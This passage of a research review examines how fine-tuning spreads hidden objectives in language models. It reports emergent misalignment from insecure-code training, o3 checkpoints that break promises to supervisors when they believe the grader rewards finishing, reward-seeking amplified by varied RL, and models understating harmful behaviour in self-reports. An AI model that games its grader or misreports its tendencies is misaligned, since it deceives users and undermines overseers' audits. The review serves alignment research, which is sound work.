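Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training to see when the misalignment appeared. Training on code lasted about 40 steps. For each run that ended in misalignment, they found the last checkpoint with no significant gap and measured how much of the insecure-coding habit the model had learned by then.

On average, a model had learned 93% of the coding habit by its last safe checkpoint. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned all of it by step 8 and was still as well aligned as its secure-code copy, but by the end of training the alignment gap between them was 4.42 points. In five of the seven misaligned runs, stopping early would have avoided the gap and kept at least 90% of the habit. The worst case was a run of Qwen3-235B, which had learned only 75% by its last safe checkpoint.

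These figures probably make early stopping look slightly better than it is. A checkpoint counted as safe if the gap was not statistically significant, and 720 completions may be too few to detect a small gap. Because the researchers searched backwards and stopped at the first checkpoint that passed, they could also have picked one that passed by luck.

OpenAI's service doesn't give customers checkpoints, so the GPT-4o experiment used a learning rate of 3% of the default instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the coding habit.

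Atkinson and colleagues saw a similar order of events with the shoppers, where Qwen3-32B learned to make good choices before it could report its weights accurately. In both cases, the trained behaviour came first and a wider effect followed, even though the kind of training data did not change.

Schreiber and Goldstein describe the later effect as a product of overtraining, in which further updates change related behaviour after the model has mastered the task. But the models went through the data only once, so the later steps used new examples. By step 8, DeepSeek-V3.1 had trained on about 1,000 examples, and another 4,000 or so followed. If a model treats each flawed program as evidence about what sort of assistant it should be, the later examples would add to that evidence even after its coding had stopped changing. Repeating the first 1,000 examples for the remaining steps would help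 show whether the extra updates or the extra evidence caused the misalignment. Equally strong misalignment would suggest the updates did, while misalignment that appeared only with new examples would suggest the evidence did.

Sometimes the narrow and broad effects appear together. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base became significantly less truthful on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people and models often answer with common falsehoods. This happened almost from the start, when the model had learned only 6% of the habit of writing insecure code. It may have learned something general, such as deceiving the user, and produced insecure code as one instance of it. With medical advice, misalignment typically appeared after about 39% of the total fall in training loss, and no model completed 90% of that fall without becoming misaligned. The timing seems to depend heavily on how close the training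 subject is to the test questions.

A model that behaves well at an early checkpoint may still have changed in ways that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Schreiber and Goldstein gave their two consistently misaligned models hostile system prompts, including one that told them to be evil. With that prompt, 45% of the early-stopped DeepSeek's answers were misaligned, compared with 36% for the secure-code copy and 74% for the fully trained model. For Qwen3-235B, hostile prompts produced misaligned answers 43% to 48% of the time in the early-stopped model, compared with 21% to 27% in the secure-code copy and 52% to 53% in the fully trained model. Early stopping seems to have prevented most of the change in DeepSeek, but in Qwen the change had probably already happened, and early stopping only kept it from showing without a hostile prompt.

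### Siding with the grader

Long training can also strengthen an objective in reinforcement learning, where an automatic grader scores the model's own attempts. The intended objective might be to do what the user wants, but "do whatever the grader rewards" fits the scores equally well, and a model can learn it without anyone stating it.

The two objectives lead to the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what models believed about their grader. They used checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with the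 two preferences reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to its supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader wanted. The early checkpoint's honesty depended on this much less, but its results are harder to interpret because training on either set of documents made it break far fewer promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that training on so much text about honesty made both copies more honest.

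Later checkpoints might also absorb new documents better, whoever the documents are about. The researchers tested this on 14 sets of coding tasks, using harmless style preferences such as whether to use double quotes. When the documents gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences, later checkpoints followed the grader's more often. The effect changed much less during training when the conflict was between two other parties, so the growing influence was mostly specific to the grader.

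Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Switching the grader's supposed preference changed behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 points in a version trained to cheat. This tendency grew even when the cheating examples did not mention a wish to please graders.

The models did not always write down that they were aiming at the grader. On tests designed to reveal this tendency, two o3 checkpoints took the action aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts but reasoned about graders in only 30% to 32%. Højmark and colleagues therefore measure the objective by its effect on behaviour rather than by the model's account of it.

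The finding may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not reproduce the finding. This was one person's project during a training course, so it is a less thorough test than the original, but anyone can check it because the code, training documents and results are public.

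### How reward strengthens a trait it never mentions

A grader doesn't have to look for a trait to make it more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this using the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, where training reproduces answers in proportion to their reward,

change in the average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward.

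Suppose that 40% of a model's answers are meant to please the grader and earn an average reward of 0.7, while the rest earn 0.5. The average reward is 0.58, and the covariance between the trait and the reward is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.048. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives 0.083, so the share of answers meant to please the grader rises from 40% to about 48% in one round. The share would rise by the same amount if the trait didn't help earn the reward but only tended to occur in better answers.

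The equation held in a small simulation where the reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. Traits became more common if they tended to accompany good actions and rarer if they tended to accompany bad ones. A longer run gives these correlations more rounds to take effect, which would fit the growing influence of the grader in o3.

### Why varied training may favour general goals

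The variety of training tasks could matter as much as the length of training. *Physics of RL*, which studies the question with a toy mathematical model, proposes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can increase reward on every kind of task, while a trick specific to one kind of coding task helps only there. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers could use it to test arguments like this one.

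A simplified calculation shows how variety in training environments can favour a general strategy. Suppose training lasts 1,000 rounds, and each round makes every strategy that would succeed in that round's environment 1% stronger. Each environment has a trick that works only there, and each trick starts 1,000 times as strong as the general strategy of pleasing the grader.

The total amount of training is the same regardless of the number of environments. With one environment, the trick and the general strategy grow at the same rate, so the trick keeps its lead of 1,000 to 1. With two, each trick grows in only half the rounds, and its lead shrinks to about 7 to 1. With four, the general strategy finishes 1.7 times as strong as any trick, and with ten, nearly 8 times as strong.

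The effect resembles the earlier illustration with gradients, where a change that helped with every example eventually outgrew changes that each helped with only one. But the calculation leaves out the fact that reinforcement learning can strengthen a strategy only when the model tries it, so training may never strengthen a very rare one.

In the toy model from *Physics of RL*, variety can make up for rarity. The less likely a model is to think about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be before such thinking takes over. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the boundary is close to a straight line, which means that the variety needed follows a power law:

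variety needed ≈ constant × (starting probability)^(−k), with k greater than 0.

If this relationship holds for real models, making a strategy rarer at the start would delay its spread but not rule it out, because enough added variety could still bring it back. Real training environments also overlap in many ways, so counting them may be a poor measure of variety.

Adding variety to the training data does not always make an objective generalize. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary helpful answers into their political training data, the model's opinions shifted less. Those answers were unrelated to the political outlook, so they diluted the evidence for it. In the calculation above, by contrast, every new environment rewards the same general strategy, so the evidence for that strategy grows while each narrow trick is supported by a smaller share of the data.

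Treutlein and colleagues point out that if a fact were deleted from pretraining data, the remaining clues would be scattered among many irrelevant documents, which could make the fact harder to infer than in their experiments. They add that the greater diversity of pretraining text might also help. A model trained on a fact's consequences in many different settings would be less able to rely on a shortcut that works in only one.

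## Is one capacity at work in both cases?

A model that identifies City 50337 as Paris and a model that calls itself risk-seeking have both gone beyond their training examples. Whether one capacity explains both depends on what "the same capacity" means. It could mean that:

- the two problems have the same structure;
- the same learning process solves both;
- training makes the same kind of change inside the model;
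- the two abilities rise and fall together, so that a model that is good at one is also good at the other.

Inferring hidden facts and inferring unstated preferences are problems with the same structure, and the internal changes in the model look alike. Neither similarity shows that a model capable of one is also capable of the other, and there is little direct evidence on whether this is so. Some of the apparent differences between facts and preferences may instead depend on whether the hidden variable is tied to a name.

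### The same structure of problem

Evans counts both function learning and persona learning as inductive. His reading list groups the work on hidden cities and functions with the work on models trained to gamble, but it puts the work on emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and shoppers with random tastes among miscellaneous related papers. The headings organize the literature but don't explain what happens inside a model.

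Macbeth's choices show how close the two kinds of problem can be. His scoring formula turns five differences between two condos into a letter, just as `kwoats` turns one number into another, and the formula doesn't depend on his wanting anything. An estate agent could rank condos with an index that uses the same five weights, and "Which condo ranks higher?" would then always have the same answer as "Which condo would Macbeth choose?" An ideal reasoner would need the same number of examples in both cases.

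The experiments on facts and preferences were not matched in this way. A distance reveals more than a choice does, and a taste for gambling takes far less information to specify than a city. The experiments also differ in whether a name marks the hidden variable:

| | Tied to a name | Not tied to a name |
|---|---|---|
| A fact or rule | City 50337, `kwoats` | The unnamed mixture of two functions |
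| A preference | Macbeth's taste in condos | A taste for gambling |

The City 50337 and gambling cases differ in both the kind of variable and the name, so either could explain a difference in their results.

### Is it reasoning, or linking a name to a concept?

When the results of *Connecting the Dots* appeared online in 2024, readers disagreed about whether "reasoning" was the right word. One commenter argued that training merely links a new name to a concept the model already has.

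Suppose the hidden function is x − 176. On this account, the early layers detect the function's name, slightly later layers represent the concept "subtract 176", and the remaining layers compute its implications and put them into words. A model can already discuss x − 176 when a user types it, so before fine-tuning it lacks only the link from the name to the concept. At first, the name activates every concept slightly and at random. Each update then strengthens its link to the concept that best predicts the outputs, until the name reliably activates "subtract 176".

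The model can then define the function because pretraining on code and maths homework taught it to describe such ideas. It need not have seen x − 176 before, since models can also handle new combinations of familiar ideas. This account is therefore compatible with the success with x + 883 and with the unnamed mixture, where the general form of the prompt could take the place of a name. The commenter thought that if this counts as reasoning, producing any token might count too.

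The account extends easily to gambling, where training could link being offered a choice to the concept of risk-taking, instead of linking a name to a function. Macbeth is a harder case because no ready-made concept combines a strong dislike of high ceilings with a mild liking for natural light. Training would have to build one from several links.

Another commenter raised the more worrying possibility that later training could build new concepts out of ones that earlier training had created. A model might then accumulate concepts that appear nowhere in its data and that nobody knows how to bring out. GPT-3.5 had limited success at feeding one hidden function into another, which suggests that combining learned concepts in this way was difficult for models of that generation.

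One author agreed that such explanations made sense but pointed out that the models predicted training answers much more reliably than they stated the hidden variable. If fine-tuning only had to build one link and pretraining had supplied everything else, a model that predicted well should also have given good definitions. It often did not, so generalisation was not automatic.

This dispute is partly about words. No single distance identifies Paris, so the whole process combines evidence, even if each update only strengthens a link. But the author's reply raises a factual problem for the simple version of the account. Training may lower the loss without involving the concept, for example by memorising a table of outputs or changing late layers that lead directly to the answer. The model would then predict correctly without being able to explain the rule.

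### The same change inside the model

In Gemma, adding a single vector could produce the right answers about a city, a function or an attitude to risk. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* interprets the risk result as a sign that models know their own tendencies partly through introspection. The function result makes this less convincing, because a vector also helped Gemma answer questions about 3x + 2, which doesn't require the model to observe its own attitudes. A vector can supply a concept for the model to describe, whether or not the concept is about the model.

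The two cases also differ. Wang and colleagues placed the vector differently for risk than for cities and functions, and adapters in every layer worked only for risk. A risky choice has no code name at which to put a vector, so the difference in placement doesn't necessarily mean that facts and preferences need different changes.

The shoppers help here because their preferences do have names. Atkinson and colleagues put adapters in all 40 layers of Qwen3-14B, which learned to choose well but could not report the weights behind its choices. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, the reports became much more accurate. Training only later layers did not help. With the first 20 or more layers frozen, the reports were almost unrelated to the choices, and with the first 5, 10 or 15 frozen, the relationship was negative. The improvement therefore came from which layers were trained,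 not from training fewer parameters.

In this respect, Macbeth's tastes look more like a hidden function than like a taste for gambling. For both the shoppers and the functions, models with adapters in every layer did well on the training task but poorly on questions about the hidden variable, while models with adapters only in earlier layers did better on those questions. The similarity is imperfect, since Qwen3-32B learned to report accurately with adapters in every layer, but it suggests that the name may explain some of the difference between cities and gambling.

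The linking account would explain why early layers matter. The layers that put ideas into words can use information about Macbeth only if it enters before them. Information that enters later can still affect the choice between A and B, but the model can't use it in a description. Atkinson and colleagues found support for this by removing the adapters from Qwen3-32B layer by layer. The later checkpoint, whose reports were accurate, responded to these removals five or six layers earlier than the checkpoint with poor reports. The researchers do not know why further training moved the information to earlier layers.

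Layer depth alone does not separate facts from dispositions. In Gemma 3, the best single layer for risk came later than those for Tokyo and the function. In the models that Bozoukov and colleagues trained, the best layer was 19 for risk, 16 for the word game and 6 for insecure code. These models have different numbers of layers, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they show no consistent boundary between facts and dispositions.

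Bozoukov and colleagues also removed from each risk vector whatever it shared with a vector for insecure code. With the edited vectors, 92% to 100% of answers about risk still fitted the training. The reverse operation left 82% to 87% of answers about insecure code intact. They conclude that the model represents its self-knowledge separately in each domain.

This is poor evidence against a single capacity that covers both facts and preferences. Risk-taking and insecure coding are both dispositions, so the same argument would imply that each disposition needs its own capacity. A shared capacity would more plausibly lie in the original layers that turn a vector into answers, and similarity between vectors does not measure what those layers do.

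### Abilities that rise and fall together

The comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini suggested that size matters little for reporting preferences, but results for the Qwen3 family differed. Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on the same 100 shoppers. In all of them, the correlation between the weights behind their choices and the true weights reached about 0.9, but only the largest showed signs of learning to report those weights. The reports of the 4-billion and 8-billion models ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which the researchers cannot fully explain.

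This resembles the results for hidden facts, where GPT-4 usually beat GPT-3.5 on the other questions but was no better at predicting new training examples. In both cases, the stronger model's advantage was in using the variable outside the training task. GPT-4o-mini may be capable enough that GPT-4o has no advantage in reporting.

The resemblance is the best evidence that the two abilities go together, but it does not show that they share a cause, because larger models are better at most things. Older children are likewise both taller and better at arithmetic, though height does not help them add. A better test would compare models of the same size. If the models that are unusually good at stating hidden functions are also unusually good at stating hidden preferences, size could not explain the link.

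Such a test needs many models. A correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level with five models, but only about 0.36 with 30. Researchers have tested Gemma 3 12B on the cities, functions and risky-choice tasks under similar conditions, but one model cannot show whether abilities vary together across models.

### Using a hidden variable and stating it

In the 2024 discussion, a reader asked whether a model that gets a function's definition wrong makes the corresponding mistakes when it predicts outputs. One of the authors ran a quick check. For each pairing of a fine-tuned model with a function, the check compared accuracy on inputs outside the training range with accuracy in defining the function. The correlation was only about 0.16.

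The author then examined one model trained on the function 1.75x. On inputs outside the training range, the model's accuracy was 82%, with errors especially below −100. Its definitions of the function were much worse, and included 2x, 2.8x, 3.5x, 15.72x and several memory addresses. Using 3.5x would have made every prediction twice the correct value, but the model's predictions fitted the true function much better than they fitted its own definitions.

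This was an informal check, and noise could have lowered the correlation. For example, a memory address counts as a wrong definition regardless of what the model has learned about the function. If only half of the variation in each score reflected real differences between the model–function pairs, correcting for the noise would raise the correlation from 0.16 to 0.16/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.32. Even then, a model's success at predicting outputs would leave most of its success at defining a function unexplained.

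For the shoppers, the correlation between the weights GPT-4o reported and the weights it used was .54. That figure measures how closely the two sets of weights match, while the 0.16 measures whether accurate predictions tend to accompany accurate definitions, so the two figures don't show that models state preferences more than three times as well as functions. A set of reported weights could have the right signs and still be too imprecise to count as a correct definition.

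A fairer comparison is whether a model's behaviour is closer to the truth or to its own description. It was closer to the truth for 1.75x and for GPT-4o's choices, which had a correlation of .84 with the true weights. Qwen3-32B started with a large gap of this kind, but most of it disappeared with further training. Facts and preferences therefore show the same pattern, although the size of the gap depends on the model and the training.

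The gap can also appear without fine-tuning. In *Elicitation Matters* (2026), models received a few points from an unknown function in their prompt. In some trials, the models predicted values that roughly followed a rising straight line, but when asked to describe the pattern, they called it unclear and reported low confidence. A model can estimate a missing point from nearby points without forming a description of the whole curve.

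Atkinson and colleagues looked for an internal difference between models that can state what they use and models that cannot. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on a single new shopper, with one adapter on the early Qwen3-32B checkpoint and the other on the later one. Both adapters produced good choices, but only the one on the later checkpoint produced accurate reports.

The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions. The similarity averaged 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. In the accurate models, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In the inaccurate models, reporting depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49, which comes too late to affect the layers that produce the report.

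They checked this by switching on only the parts that mattered most for one task and testing the model on the other. To recover the same share of the adapter's effect, the accurate models needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts as the other group. However, the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so the method cannot reliably classify a single model. Applying the same measurement to hidden functions would show whether a model that can define `kwoats` also uses shared parts to compute and describe it.

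### Finding an objective by asking

A model can use what it has learned before it can state it accurately, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to find a hidden objective by asking the model about it. At the early checkpoint, Qwen3-32B chose according to the shoppers' preferences but described them badly. If an unwanted objective developed in the same way, a model could act on it for much of its training before it could report it, even if it had no tendency to conceal anything.

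Asking a model about its preferences can still work, since the gambling and shopping models described preferences that no training example stated. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) tested whether self-descriptions follow later changes. The researchers retrained models that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned, using either 800 correct answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of secure code. The models' assessments of their own alignment shifted with the realignment, so they were probably not just repeating a fixed description. However, training that improves a model's behaviour might also make its self-description more flattering.

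Models report their tendencies much less accurately when asked about situations they know only from a description. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), the correlation between direct self-reports and behaviour was just 0.04. It rose to 0.22 when models chose which of two situations would bring out more of a behaviour, but that still accounts for only about 5% of the variation. Models also understated their harmful behaviour, by 0.19 on average and by 0.42 on the PropensityBench benchmark.

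The researchers tested whether shame or concealment explained the understatement by using a survey technique that lets respondents give a count without admitting to any particular item. The technique did not recover the missing information. Asking about a generic subject removed most of the understatement and gave a correlation of 0.16, higher than asking the model directly about itself. The models' answers seem to draw mainly on general expectations, unlike in the shopper case, where general expectations could not predict the random weights.

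Even when a model's self-reports match its behaviour, the connection may be easy to break. Kocielnik and colleagues combined one vector that changed a model's risk-taking with another that changed its questionnaire answers. When they set the vectors in opposite directions, reported and actual risk-taking diverged in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could therefore sound more cautious while taking more risks. This method required direct access to the model's activations. Ordinary fine-tuning may connect self-reports and behaviour more closely, as the gambling experiments suggest.

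A denial should therefore count for little, especially from a small model or an early checkpoint. A specific admission is more informative if neither the original model nor a model trained towards the opposite objective makes it. Even then, an auditor needs to observe the behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues built some vectors from models' own choices in one gambling game, and these kept only 7% of their effect in another, so what looks like a general tendency to take risks may be specific to one game.

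### An experiment that could decide the matter

A direct test would give one family of models the same evidence and change only what the evidence is about. What follows is a proposal. It would use the five Qwen3 sizes and 100 sets of five random weights, each for a different kind of purchase. Every set would appear in three versions, with identical attributes, numbers and answers:

| Hidden variable | Training question | Later question |
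|---|---|---|
| A fact | Which condo ranks higher on the Macbeth Index? | How much does each attribute count in the index? |
| Someone else's preference | Which condo would Macbeth choose? | How much does each attribute matter to Macbeth? |
| The model's own preference | Which condo do you choose? | How much does each attribute matter to you? |

Each copy of a model would train on one version. Each example would carry the same amount of information in every version, but the versions might not be equally plausible to the model before training. For example, a model may learn more easily that an index rewards low ceilings than that the model itself likes them. Before training, the experimenters would therefore measure the probability the original model assigns to the answers in each version, and keep only sets of weights for which the three probabilities are close.

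They would also need to distinguish a specific preference from a general one. In half of the runs, the 100 sets of weights would be unrelated. In the other half, all of them would strongly favour low prices, so the indexes would share a general rule and the model's own choices would share a general disposition, like the taste for gambling. This would fill in the table of named and unnamed variables with matched data.

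After training, each model would choose between new pairs of condos, state the weights, and use them on a different task, such as picking the renovation that would most improve a condo's ranking or appeal. The experimenters would save checkpoints throughout training and compare the versions at checkpoints where they predicted new choices equally well. A copy trained on randomly reassigned answers would show how much of any change came from the wording alone.

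The same interventions would then apply to every version:

- **Restrict the training.** Train adapters only in early layers, only in late layers, or in all of them, and see when accurate statements appear.
- **Move a vector.** Train a vector at the word "Macbeth" using questions about the index, then add it at the same word in questions about Macbeth's taste.
- **Compare the parts in use.** Measure whether the parts of the adapter that matter for prediction also matter for statements, as Atkinson and colleagues did.

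The right baseline for the moved vector is its effect on a reworded question about the index. If the vector works about as well for Macbeth's taste as for the reworded question, the later layers are probably using it in the same way. Comparing the directions of separately trained vectors would be less informative, because vectors with different directions can have the same effect.

If one capacity is at work, all three versions should produce accurate statements at similar model sizes and stages of training, and should fail under the same restrictions. If facts and preferences need different capacities, the index should differ from both kinds of preference even though the data match. The index and Macbeth might also behave alike while the model's own preference behaves differently. Existing results make this plausible, and it would mean that the important distinction is between knowing about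 a preference and having one.

To test whether the abilities vary together, experimenters would need perhaps 30 models of one size, ideally from separate pretraining runs. They would check whether models that are better at stating the index are also better at stating preferences, after controlling for how well each model predicts the training answers.

A further test, mainly of the model's own preference, would be to ask it to plan a trip or recommend a gift, without mentioning any of the 100 kinds of purchase, and see whether it favours cheap options. A model that learned only about indexes should shift little towards them. If it shifts just as much as the first model, the training has probably made low prices more prominent in general, and the result would not be evidence that the first model had taken on an objective.

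Weighted sums are simple, so the result might not extend to goals that a model pursues over many steps. The word game could provide a harder test. One copy of a model would learn to predict the lines of a named player, while another would learn to produce the same lines as its own. The experimenters would then ask both copies about the secret word and check whether either steered an ordinary conversation towards it.
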